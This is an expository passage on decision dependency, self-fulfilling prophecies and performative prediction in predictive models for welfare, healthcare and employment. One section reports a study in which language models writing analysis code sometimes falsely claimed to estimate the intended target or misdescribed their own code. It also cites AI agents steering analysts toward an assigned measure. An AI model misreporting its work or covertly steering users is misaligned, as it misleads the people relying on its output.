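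Nobody can check this directly, because nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated children without an investigation. In simulated data, where both potential outcomes were known, the doubly robust test came closest to the truth and the ordinary test picked the wrong model. Coston and colleagues also compared the models with later decisions by social workers. Children whom social workers eventually placed outside the home should mostly have been at high risk from the start. If each model had screened in half of all calls, about the actual rate, the recorded-risk model would have screened out nearly 50% of these children and the baseline-risk model 27%. The recorded-risk model was also slightly worse than guessing at ranking investigated children by their chance of placement, with an AUC of 0.48, compared with 0.62 for the baseline-risk model. This check assumes that social workers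 judge danger well, and 0.62 is not a high score, but a result worse than chance is hard to explain if the recorded-risk model is a sound measure of risk.

Decision dependency can also distort checks for fairness. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys get it, and every boy who gets it passes. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without tutoring will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because the tutored boys passed. An auditor who relied on recorded outcomes would wrongly conclude that the model is biased against boys.

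### Whether language models notice the problem

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested whether the models account for decision dependency. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic a description of a dataset and ten sample rows, and asked for code to build a predictive model. Six were available in August 2026, and Zhang and Coston added five newer ones in September.

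Zhang and Coston used three settings: screening child-welfare calls, choosing patients for a care-management program, and choosing jobseekers for training. In each, the right target was the expected outcome without the intervention. They accepted code that trained only on people who had not received the intervention, used inverse weights, or included the intervention as an input and set it to zero when predicting. They wrote seven versions of the prompt and sent each one 30 times per model and dataset, for 9,240 responses in all. Another language model scored the responses without running the code. In the main check on the newer models, its assessment of the code matched a human author's in 104 of 105 cases.

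The table gives the share of responses with acceptable code, first for the older models and then for the newer ones:

| Guidance in the prompt | Child welfare | Employment | Healthcare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 23% | 20% / 78% | 0% / 2% |
| Plain description of how decisions affect outcomes and how people will use the model | 51% / 100% | 51% / 99% | 57% / 99% |
| Same, with a brief mention of the target | 56% / 99% | 79% / 100% | 67% / 99% |
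| Same, with a full definition of the target | 68% / 100% | 78% / 100% | 72% / 99% |
| Target in mathematical notation, with the ignorability assumption | 93% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 96% / 100% |
| Instruction to train only on people without the intervention | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Mathematical target, assumption and training instruction | 99% / 100% | 99% / 100% | 100% / 100% |

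The newer models needed only a plain description of the situation to write the right code. But an analyst who knows to describe how past decisions affected the outcomes has already noticed the problem. Analysts who haven't noticed it will send something like the prompt with no guidance, and will often get code for the wrong model.

Many responses to that prompt explained the problem but left it in the code. Among the newer models, this happened in 86 of 150 child-welfare responses (57%), 60 of 150 healthcare responses (40%) and 21 of 150 employment responses (14%). GPT-6 Astra explained the problem in 28 of its 30 child-welfare responses and fixed it in none. The child-welfare prompt asked for a model of the recorded outcome, though it added that the model would inform future screening decisions. Many of these responses also included a clear warning that the predictions were not estimates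 of risk without intervention (63 of the 86 in child welfare, 25 of the 60 in healthcare and all 21 in employment).

Some responses also contained false assurances, which are worse. With the three plain-language prompts, 8.1% of the older models' responses contained a false claim to estimate the intended target, or a wrong description of their own code alongside a claim of success. For the newer models this fell to 0.15%. Unstated assumptions remained common. When the prompt told models to train only on people without the intervention, 2.4% of the older models' correct responses and 21% of the newer models' included any assumption that makes this approach valid.

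Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on employment because that dataset is famous in research on causal effects. The healthcare data came from the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, which is famous for a different problem, the use of cost as a proxy for need. That may be why the newer models named related studies in 26% of their healthcare responses, against 1.6% of their employment responses, but rarely dealt with decision dependency in healthcare.

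The mistake also matters more in practice for some datasets than for others. In the child-welfare data, which Zhang and Coston generated themselves, workers selected about half of the calls for investigation, and investigation cut the average risk from 30% to 10%. The average recorded risk would then be about 20%, a third lower than the risk without investigation. In the healthcare data, only 0.9% of patients were in the program, so recorded and baseline costs could hardly differ on average, though they might for the patients most likely to be enrolled.

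People may not catch these errors. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which researchers told expert analysts' AI agents to favor a randomly assigned outcome measure, and 92% of the analysts chose it.

### Highest risk and greatest benefit

Even a perfect estimate of baseline risk does not show whom to help. In an invented example, help reduces the risk of a bad outcome from 0.80 to 0.75 in group A, and from 0.40 to 0.20 in group B. A program with 100 places that ranks people by risk will give every place to group A and prevent 5 bad outcomes. Giving the places to group B would prevent 20.

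If every place costs the same and the aim is to prevent as many bad outcomes as possible, the program should rank people by benefit. Whenever someone with a place would benefit less than someone without one, swapping them prevents more bad outcomes. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general result of research on targeting with a limited budget.

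Businesses face the same choice when they try to keep customers. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) write in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same* that the aim is to find the customers whom an offer will cause to stay, who may not be the ones most likely to leave. Some customers have already made up their minds, and an offer may remind others to cancel. Fernández-Loría and Provost cite Eva Ascarza's 2018 paper "Retention Futility" as evidence that targeting by risk can work badly. They also cite an experiment at a telephone company in which using a model of who would leave raised the top-up rate among likely leavers by more than 50%. This result shows that targeting by risk can help, but not that it works better than targeting by benefit.

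A larger test comes from Wisconsin, which since 2012 has predicted which students in grades 5 to 8 will fail to finish high school on time. Schools use the predictions to decide whom to help. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues followed about 215,000 students in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023). The predictions were fairly good, with an AUC of 0.80. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and under 70% of those labeled high-risk.

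Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to find out whether the labels helped students. The system labels students high-risk if their score, after an adjustment for uncertainty, falls below 0.785. Students just above and just below that line are nearly identical apart from the label, so a jump in graduation rates at the line is probably due to the label. Among 1,888 students close to the line, in districts that used the system, a high-risk label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6 points, so the label may have helped a good deal or not at all. The method measures the effect only near the line, not among the students at greatest risk.

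Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each student, and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as size and average test scores. They used each model to select the 11% of students with the lowest predicted chances of graduating. Of the students selected with individual data, 61% graduated, compared with 68% of those selected with school and district data. The individual model was better at finding future dropouts, but using it would not produce more graduates if help raised every student's chance of graduating by the same 5 percentage points, except for students almost certain to graduate already. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students per grade, so helping 11% of them would then produce roughly 360 more graduates with either model.

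This argument depends on help working equally well in both groups. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear evidence that its effect differed between groups of students, but their estimates were too noisy to rule this out. Students chosen by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so extra support may have been more likely to help them graduate. However, that model misses struggling students in good schools. About 10% of students were not on its list even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

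Liu and colleagues describe a six-year randomized trial at Georgia State University in which a data-driven advising program raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. But the trial tested the whole program, so it is unclear how much the predictions contributed.

### Ranking actions without knowing exact effects

Estimating benefit is hard, but a good decision does not require an exact estimate. Suppose a firm should send an offer to any customer whose chance of buying would rise by at least 1 percentage point as a result, and for one customer the true effect is 2 points. An estimate of 10 points is far too high but still leads the firm to send the offer correctly, while an estimate of 0.5 points is much closer to the truth but leads the firm to withhold an offer it should send.

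Fernández-Loría and Provost therefore argue that developers should judge a model by its regret, the expected loss from following it instead of the best policy. If Y is now something good, such as profit, a* is the best policy and â is the model's policy, then

Regret = E[Y(a*(X)) − Y(â(X))]

Errors in estimating the effects of actions add to regret only when they change how the actions are ranked. In theory, perfect estimates would give perfect decisions, but Fernández-Loría and Provost report that even with more than half a billion observations, models trained directly to choose actions can do better than models trained to estimate effects.

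They also argue that confounded data can be good enough for decisions. Advertisers tend to show ads to people who were likely to buy anyway, which makes the ads look more effective than they are. If ads also work best on likely buyers, the estimates will be too high but may still rank people correctly by how much the ads affect them. A large biased dataset can then lead to better decisions than a small experiment with noisy results.

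Whether biased data still rank the actions correctly depends on the direction of the bias. Doctors tend to treat the sickest patients, which makes treatment look worse than it is. In the invented hospital, a decision maker who used the overall death rates would rank the actions in the wrong order. A decision maker cannot tell from the biased data whether the ranking is correct. Fernández-Loría and Provost still recommend randomized experiments for testing a policy, and such a test usually takes much less data than training an accurate model of individual effects.

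A field called decision-focused learning builds the decision into training. Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, gives the example of a driver with two routes. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on a feature x, such as the weather. The straight line that best fits the past costs crosses 1 at x = 4, but the driver should really switch routes at about x = 1. A line that fits the data worse overall but crosses in the right place leads to better decisions. The training loss in this approach is

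(actual cost of the action chosen using the prediction) − (actual cost of the best action)

This loss is hard to minimise because a small change in a prediction usually leaves the chosen action, and therefore the loss, unchanged. The training algorithm then has no direction to follow, so developers often use smoother substitutes. According to Liu, training on the decision loss is most useful when the model is too simple to fit the truth everywhere, as with a straight line through curved data. If the model can fit the truth, ordinary training may learn faster, because the decision loss discards information about how far off each prediction was.

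In its basic form, decision-focused learning also requires the outcome of every possible action, including those not taken. A driver choosing between two roads can look up past traffic on both. But a hospital observes only one of each patient's potential outcomes, so decision-focused learning does not remove its problem of decision dependency.

The best decision can depend on practical limits that no measure of accuracy includes. Chan and colleagues give an example with 100 people, of whom 10% will ask for a service on their own and 60% will ask if someone contacts them. If the service has 40 places, contacting the 40 people with the highest scores produces about 30 requests and leaves 10 places unused, so it should contact 60 people instead. If it has only 10 places and assigns them at random, it should contact 30 people, so that fewer requests from low-scoring people compete for those places.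 In a simulation based on sepsis data from eight hospitals, using a model with an AUC of 0.806 got help to up to 22.8% more of the patients who needed it than using a model with an AUC of 0.826. The simulation counted how many patients in need were served, which doesn't show how many deaths were prevented.

### The case for using risk anyway

One good reason to allocate help by risk is that risk is usually easier to estimate than the effect of the help. Suppose 1,000 people receive help from a program and 1,000 do not, and about 40% of each group have a bad outcome. The standard error of each group's rate is about 1.5 percentage points, which is small compared with 40. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, which is large if the true effect is 5 points. Finding out who benefits more than whom requires comparing several such differences, each with its own error. If nobody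 has tried the program yet, there are no data on its effects.

Risk can even be a better guide to benefit than a direct estimate of benefit. Fernández-Loría and Provost used data on nearly 14 million people from a randomized advertising experiment. They trained one model to predict the effect of an ad and another to predict only who would buy without seeing it. Because 85% of the people saw the ad, the second model had less than a sixth as much training data, but it was better at finding the people on whom the ad worked. People who were likely to buy anyway also responded more to the ad, and purchases were easier to predict than effects. Fernández-Loría and Provost expect this to happen when outcomes and effects are correlated, outcomes are easier to estimate, and the decision maker only needs a ranking. Groups A and B above don't meet the first condition, and a decision maker needs some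 evidence about effects to know whether the conditions hold.

A different argument is that people in the greatest danger have the strongest claim to help, even if it does them less good than it would do others. Child-welfare agencies screen by risk because they have a duty to respond whenever there is serious reason to think a child is in danger. Zhang and Coston note that employment services can likewise choose to help either the people with the worst prospects or those who would gain most. In the invented example, members of group A are twice as likely to have a bad outcome, but choosing to help them results in 15 more bad outcomes overall than helping the other group. Statistics can measure that difference but can't determine whether it is acceptable in order to help the people at greater risk.

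None of this justifies using recorded risk. An agency that wants to help the people in most danger needs to know how much danger they would be in without help. Past records will understate that danger for people whom help has protected.

Ranking people by benefit can also reproduce flaws in the help being offered. Coston and colleagues imagine a second school, where boys and girls have equal access to a tutor who is good only at preparing boys for the exam. An accurate model of benefit would assign every place to boys. The girls at risk of failing need a different tutor, but they would get no help.

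## Predictions that come true or fail because someone acted on them

The records used to train a model contain the effects of past decisions. Once people use the model, its predictions lead to new decisions, which can determine whether the predictions come true.

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the best-known form of a prediction that affects its own outcome. His example was an imaginary bank in 1932. The Last National Bank is solvent, but a rumor spreads that it is not, and depositors queue to withdraw their savings. The bank fails because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once. The rumor was false when it started and came true because people believed it.

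Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief about a situation that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. He called the result a "reign of error", because the prophet can cite the outcome as proof of being right. His main concern was racism. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, arguing that they broke strikes. Shut out of most jobs, many Black workers had little choice but to work for employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to confirm the charge. In industries where unions later admitted them, Black strikebreaking almost disappeared, which suggests that the exclusion had caused it.

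The opposite case is a self-defeating prediction, such as a flood warning that gets people to build a dam. Merton mentioned these only in a footnote, as "suicidal" prophecies. He thought both kinds occurred only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not change its orbit.

Merton's definition requires the belief to be false at first. In *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, King and Mertens (2023) drop this condition and require only that people's use of the prediction caused the outcome. Many models produce probabilities, which are rarely simply true or false. Such a prediction is self-fulfilling if people's responses to it make it more accurate, and self-defeating if they make it less accurate.

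### Crowds, single cases and ordinary errors

The rumor about the bank worked by reaching a crowd. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, call this macro-performativity. An epidemic forecast that frightens people into staying at home is another example. In micro-performativity, a prediction about one person changes what happens to that person, as when a doctor reads a risk score and cancels an operation, even if nobody else sees the score. These effects are easier to study than a rumor's, because a hospital knows roughly what its doctors can do with a score and can show it to some doctors and not others, while nobody can control who hears a rumor.

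King and Mertens describe an experiment on predictions about individuals that Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson published in 1968. Rosenthal and Jacobson told teachers at an elementary school that a test had identified pupils who were about to "bloom" intellectually, but they had picked these pupils, about 20% of the school, at random. Eight months later, the chosen pupils' IQ scores had risen significantly more than the others'. King and Mertens note that a later review warned against overstating the size of such effects.

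Sometimes a prediction changes only how the outcome is measured. A teacher who expects a good essay may mark it generously. If police send extra patrols to a predicted crime hotspot, they will record more crime there even if people behave as before. But if the patrols drive offenders away and someone measures crime independently, the same prediction will fail because police acted on it.

Predictions also fail for reasons unrelated to their use, for example because a hospital's patients differ from those in the training data. To distinguish these failures from those caused by acting on a prediction, we can ask what would have happened if no one had seen it. If the outcome would have been the same, the failure is an ordinary error. We can't determine this from accuracy figures alone, because they cover only what happened after people saw the prediction.

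In intensive care, it is especially hard to tell whether a prediction came true because doctors acted on it. In a blog post, *Why all self-fulfilling prophecies matter*, Mertens gives the example of Chris, a coma patient. Tests predict a poor outcome, so doctors withdraw life support and Chris dies. With more treatment, Chris might have recovered or might have died anyway. The prediction counts as correct in both cases, so follow-up studies cannot find the false alarms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, cites medical research in which such prophecies affected survival through decisions about resuscitation.

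Such a prediction can also remain in use after the facts that justified it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO, a machine that oxygenates blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. The rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants. If the machines improve enough to save these patients, the hospital will not find out, because none of them get the treatment.

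*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. This leaves less data to learn from. The remaining patients may also be unusual, since doctors who continue treatment despite a bad prognosis may have seen some sign of hope that they did not record.

### A harmful model whose accuracy improves

Checking whether a model still predicts well after doctors start using it can give a hospital the wrong answer about whether the model causes harm, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*.

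In their setting, a model f predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a single yes-or-no feature X, and the hospital treats patients whose predicted probability f(X) is above a threshold. They define two properties:

- The model is harmful to a group of patients if that group's outcomes are worse under the new policy than under the old one.
- The model is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before.

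Unlike the everyday definition, the second concerns only how well the model ranks patients, and it includes models that change nothing. The proofs assume that the hospital used to treat either everyone or no one, that it now treats only one of the two groups, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

Their example is radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital decides to reserve it for the patients likely to live longest. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, but their tumors also respond better to radiotherapy. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, with these invented survival rates:

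| Tumor | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 60% | 60% |
| Fast-growing | 40% | 20% |

At first everyone gets radiotherapy, and 100 of the 200 patients survive. A model fitted to their records predicts 60% survival for slow tumors and 40% for fast ones. The hospital then treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Patients with slow tumors still get radiotherapy, which does nothing for them, and patients with fast tumors no longer get it, although it works for them. Only 80 of 200 patients now survive.

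When a model gives only two different scores, its AUC is the average of the share of survivors who had the higher score and the share of non-survivors who had the lower score.

AUC before = ½ · (60/100) + ½ · (60/100) = 0.60

AUC after = ½ · (60/80) + ½ · (80/120) ≈ 0.71

The model ranks patients better than before because the patients it ranked lower are now dying more often.

A model is always self-fulfilling if treatment does not make the predicted outcome less likely in either group, and never self-fulfilling if treatment makes it less likely in both. So when a hospital reserves a helpful treatment for patients with a good prognosis, the AUC cannot fall. Deployment harms a group exactly when it takes away a treatment that helped them or adds one that hurts them. These results hold however accurate the model was on past data, so even an excellent validation study does not show that the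 model is safe to use.

Under these assumptions, a change in AUC does carry information, but its meaning depends on the old policy and on whom the hospital now treats:

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
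| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

Only one group's treatment changes in each row, and the AUC rises when the two groups' outcomes move further apart. A rise therefore means that the group whose treatment changed is doing even worse if its prognosis was poor, and even better if its prognosis was good.

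Suppose instead that the hospital in the radiotherapy example had treated no one and now uses a model to give radiotherapy to patients with fast tumors. Survival rises from 40% to 50%, while the AUC falls from 0.71 to 0.60. If the hospital withdrew the model because its AUC had fallen, there would be 20 more deaths in every 200 patients. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might partly explain results such as the Epic Sepsis Model's poor performance in external validation, since doctors may have acted on its warnings and prevented some of the bad outcomes. The AUC alone is not enough to distinguish this effect from a poor model.

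In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, harmful self-fulfilling models appeared without extreme treatment effects, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. Still, few hospitals treat everyone or no one, and few models use a single yes-or-no feature. The team recommends the table only for judging past deployments that nobody tested properly.

### What calibration can reveal

Calibration is a better alarm than AUC in the radiotherapy case. The model predicted 40% survival for fast tumors, and only 20% of those patients now survive. To see when a model stays calibrated, let π₀(x) be 1 if the old policy treated patients with feature x and 0 if it did not, and let π₁(x) be the same for the new policy. Then

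change in average outcome = (π₁(x) − π₀(x)) · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

A model calibrated on records from before deployment predicts each group's average outcome in those records. It stays calibrated after deployment only if those averages do not change, which means that for each group, either the treatment did not change or it has no average effect. Van Amsterdam and colleagues conclude that a model calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions.

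That is slightly too strong, because the theorem shows only that using the model did not change the predicted outcome. It does not cover other harms and benefits. If the hospital had stopped treating slow tumors instead of fast ones, survival would have stayed at 50% and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 100 patients would have avoided the side effects of a useless treatment.

Losing calibration is not always bad either. In the reversed example, the model predicts 20% survival for fast tumors and 40% of those patients survive. If nothing else had changed, the direction of the error would show whether the hospital was helping or harming them. But a new drug or a change in staffing could also have changed survival.

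Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that American and European guidance on medical AI calls for monitoring after deployment but focuses on predictive performance. They argue that hospitals need to look at how treatment and patients' outcomes change.

### What to predict instead

Better monitoring does not settle what the model should predict. Zezulka and Genin discuss this question using the example of an employment office that scores newly unemployed people by their risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers use the scores to assign limited places in training programs. Policy "hawks" want to give the best places to people at moderate risk, because they think training is wasted on those at high risk. "Doves" want to give them to those at highest risk.

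The example draws on a real dispute in Austria. Zezulka and Genin had earlier found in Swiss records that high-risk workers were less likely to get into the most effective training programs, although they stood to gain the most from them. Their risk scores were high partly because people like them had missed out on good training. If the hawks win, these workers will miss out again and stay unemployed, so their scores will seem to have been right.

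One proposed remedy is to make only forecasts that will still be correct after people react to them. Such forecasts exist in many settings, but they can go with worse policies. The radiotherapy hospital treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%. Among patients with fast tumors, 40% survive if treated and 20% if untreated. The only forecast that comes true for them is therefore 20%, which leaves them untreated. A forecast of high risk can come true in the same way in an employment office run by hawks. Zezulka and Genin object that, under this remedy, self-defeating forecasts count as a problem but self-fulfilling ones never can.

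Another remedy is to choose forecasts for their consequences. A modeler who told the doctors that patients with fast tumors had a 55% chance of survival would save 20 lives, but the forecast would be false. Zezulka and Genin imagine modelers who want to help more women back into work and notice that caseworkers in Graz favor people at moderate risk. The modelers therefore label more women there as moderate-risk. This works until the caseworkers notice that the scores have shifted. They then assume that the true risks are higher and reserve places for people labeled low-risk, who are more often men. Even if this kept working, the modelers would be making a political choice that belongs to others.

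A milder version is to adjust forecasts to make the more harmful error less likely. But overstating a woman's risk hurts her if the hawks win and helps her if the doves do, so modelers cannot know which way to adjust the forecast until the policy is decided. This approach also guards only against errors, so it does not prevent self-fulfilling forecasts, which turn out to be correct.

Decision-focused learning, which trains a model to choose actions well, avoids the deception because it openly recommends actions. Zezulka and Genin object that it does not help people who disagree about the goal. Suppose Harry has a list of the 100 workers who would gain most from training, and Doris has a list of the 100 neediest. Wallace is on Doris's list but not Harry's. Neither list shows how much training would help Wallace, so Harry and Doris cannot tell whether their disagreement matters. This objection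 is weaker when an agency has already settled its goal.

Zezulka and Genin's own proposal is to predict each person's outcome under every available option. They argue that the statement "this worker is at high risk" is ambiguous. It could mean high risk whatever the office does, or high risk unless the office helps. An ordinary model estimates recorded risk instead, which assumes that the office carries on as usual. A hawk may take the score in the first sense and give up on the worker, while a dove may take it in the second and offer training. Two numbers per person remove the ambiguity, as in this invented case:

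| Worker | Risk without training | Risk with training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% |
| B | 75% | 50% |
| C | 45% | 35% |

With two places to give, the hawk chooses B and C, and the dove leans towards A and B. They agree about B, and they can see that they otherwise disagree only about whether a 2-point improvement for A matters more than a 10-point improvement for C. Each can use the numbers without accepting the other's values.

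The dispute mostly disappears in some cases, such as the Swiss data, where Zezulka and Genin estimated that giving places to the workers at highest risk would narrow the gap between men's and women's job prospects without raising overall long-term unemployment. But they also cite evidence from randomized trials in other settings that benefit often does not rise steadily with risk, so offices elsewhere cannot count on the same result.

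The most serious objection to predicting outcomes under each option is unmeasured confounding. Caseworkers may have sent people to training because they seemed motivated, and the records might not show this. Training would then look more effective than it is. The hawk and the dove would both rely on the same wrong estimate, and might settle their argument too soon. Zezulka and Genin accept that analysts must justify the assumption of no unmeasured confounding case by case. They point to methods that can produce suitable predictions from randomized trials, but many agencies have no trial to use.

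Critics also say that ordinary forecasts are easier to make and sometimes sufficient. Zezulka and Genin agree that they are sometimes sufficient, as with the commuter's umbrella, but do not say how often. They also concede that it is hard to predict the results of an untried option with statistical methods.

Predictions of this kind could change the outcomes they describe. A doctor who reads that a patient will do well in hospital may become complacent and give worse care. Zezulka and Genin think this is unlikely if the person who reads the prediction does not deliver the help, and if the people it describes either do not see it or are told about it tactfully. That is reasonable for a caseworker who refers people to courses taught by others, but less so for a teacher who reads forecasts about their own pupils or a doctor who treats their own patients. Large programs raise another problem,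 because an office that trains thousands of people for the same few jobs will help each of them less than it helped earlier trainees.

### Measuring the effect of deployment

Whatever a model predicts, people still need to know whether using it does any good. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, define the deployment effect as

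E[Y | do(deploy the model)] − E[Y | do(do not deploy it)]

They prove that features and outcomes recorded only before deployment, or only after it, cannot determine this number without further assumptions. For example, two hospitals might have identical records before deployment, even though doctors at one would follow the model's scores and doctors at the other would ignore them.

A hospital can estimate the effect in advance by recording what doctors would do. It shows the score to one doctor and notes the treatment that doctor would choose, while another doctor, who has not seen the score, treats the patient. Analysts then use past records to estimate how patients would fare under the treatments the first doctor would choose.

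For example, suppose the radiotherapy hospital had been treating all slow tumors and 90% of fast ones. Survival would be 38% among patients with fast tumors and 49% overall. Doctors who see the scores say they would treat all slow tumors but only a quarter of fast ones. Estimated survival for fast tumors is then a quarter of 40% plus three quarters of 20%, or 25%, and estimated overall survival is 42.5%. The estimated deployment effect is a loss of 6.5 percentage points in overall survival, and the hospital can calculate it without withholding treatment from anyone.

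Like the estimates of baseline risk from past hotline calls, this method depends on overlap and ignorability, so it would fail if the hospital had always treated everyone. Doctors may also not do what they say they would.

A randomized trial needs fewer assumptions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend cluster trials, which randomly give some doctors or other caregivers access to the model and compare their patients' average outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Randomizing doctors is better than randomizing patients because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently too. If the hospital in the original example ran such a trial, about 40% of patients would survive in the group with the model and 50% in the group without it, and this difference would be visible however much the AUC improved. Raji and colleagues would also measure how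 the model changes the way decisions are made, which comparing outcomes alone can miss.

A trial tests one model used in one way. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) simulated changes to a risk score used in criminal cases and found that altering its accuracy or the decision threshold changed the measured effect. Developers update models often, and running a new trial each time is rarely practical.

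*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how a trial of an old model can set limits on the effect of a new one. It assumes that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. Suppose the old model misdiagnosed a group of patients, 70% of whom survived. If the new model diagnoses them correctly, at least 70% should survive. Suppose the old model correctly diagnosed another group, 90% of whom survived. If the new model misdiagnoses them, at most 90% should survive.

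They also assume that people rely more on a model that performs well for a given type of patient, which helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. Trial data can disprove these assumptions but cannot prove them. For example, the first assumption would be false if patients did better with a model that misdiagnosed them than with one that diagnosed them correctly.

So far Zhang and colleagues have tested the method only in simulations. It also requires that the prediction does not affect the fact being predicted. A model that detects pneumonia on an X-ray meets this requirement, because its output does not change whether the patient has pneumonia. But if doctors use a model's predictions of cancer survival to decide whom to treat, the requirement is not met.

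## Performative prediction: models judged on the data they produce

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics could not give valid forecasts of the economy, because a forecast with enough authority to be believed would cause economic activity that changed the outcome (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, *Performative Prediction*, 2023).

A forecast that allows for the public's reaction can still come true, even though people will react to the corrected forecast too. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast, but each point by which a published forecast exceeds 50% keeps enough supporters at home to lower the candidate's share by half a point. A forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 55%. If the forecaster publishes 55% instead, the result is 57.5%, so the error shrinks from 5 points to 2.5. A forecast of 56⅔% would come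 true exactly.

In 1954 Herbert Simon, writing about elections, and Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, proved that such a forecast exists under broad conditions. Let R(p) be the outcome when someone publishes the forecast p, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. A public forecast is correct if it is a fixed point:

p = R(p)

A correct public forecast exists whenever R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps. R can be drawn as a curve in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal on which the two are equal. The curve starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it, so if it has no jumps it must meet the diagonal at least once.

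Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events was making a correct private forecast, one that nobody else sees. Palacio-Vera (2023) objects in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that a forecaster must also know R, which includes how far the public will believe the forecast. If voters in the example reacted half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 58%. Although a correct forecast exists, a forecaster may never learn enough to find it.

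There may also be more than one correct prediction. In Merton's story of the Last National Bank, a forecast that the bank will fail comes true if people trust it, and so does a forecast that it will survive.

### The distribution map

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) extended this problem to machine learning, where a model makes a separate prediction for each case. Let θ be the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ a distribution D(θ) of the features and outcomes that result from deploying that model. D(θ) is the distribution under do(deploy θ).

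Deploying a predictive model can change the outcomes it predicts. For example, a bank may charge more interest to people with a high predicted risk of default, which makes them more likely to default. Deployment can also change the features the model uses as inputs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a family that buys books because a model uses the number of books in their home to predict students' success.

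The performative risk of a model is its expected loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], where Z = (X, Y) comes from D(θ)

Here θ affects both the predictions and the data. In ordinary training only the predictions depend on θ, so a developer can compare thousands of models on one dataset. Perdomo and colleagues define two kinds of solution:

- A performatively stable model has the lowest loss of any model on the data that it produces itself. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
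- A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. Every candidate is judged on the data that it would produce.

As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, stability is much easier to check than optimality. To check stability, a developer can deploy the model, collect new data, train again and see whether the result is any better. Checking optimality requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, because the data it produces never contradict it, even if a better model exists.

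The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models were used before it. This is a strong assumption, since people who were denied loans under an earlier model may still be poorer as a result. Later work allows the data to depend on past models or on several competing ones.

### A coin that responds to the forecast

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stability and optimality with a biased coin. A feature X is either 1 or −1, and the model forecasts that the probability of heads is ½ + θX. The true probability is

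½ + μX + εθX

where μ is the effect of the feature and ε is the effect of the forecast. Let both be 0.2. Before anyone uses a model, a coin with X = 1 lands heads 70% of the time, so the first model has θ = 0.20. Deploying it raises the true figure to 74%, so retraining gives θ = 0.24. The next rounds give 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence converges to 0.25. In general, retraining replaces θ with μ + εθ, so the stable value is μ / (1 − ε).

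To find the optimal model, write q for the true probability of heads and f for the forecast. As with any squared loss, the expected loss is the variance of the outcome plus the square of the forecast's own error:

q(1 − q) + (q − f)²

Substituting the formulas for q and f gives

PR(θ) = ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²

which is lowest at θ = μ / (1 − 2ε), or ⅓ in this example.

| Model | θ | Forecast when X = 1 | True probability when X = 1 | Performative risk |
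|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.1940 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.1833 |

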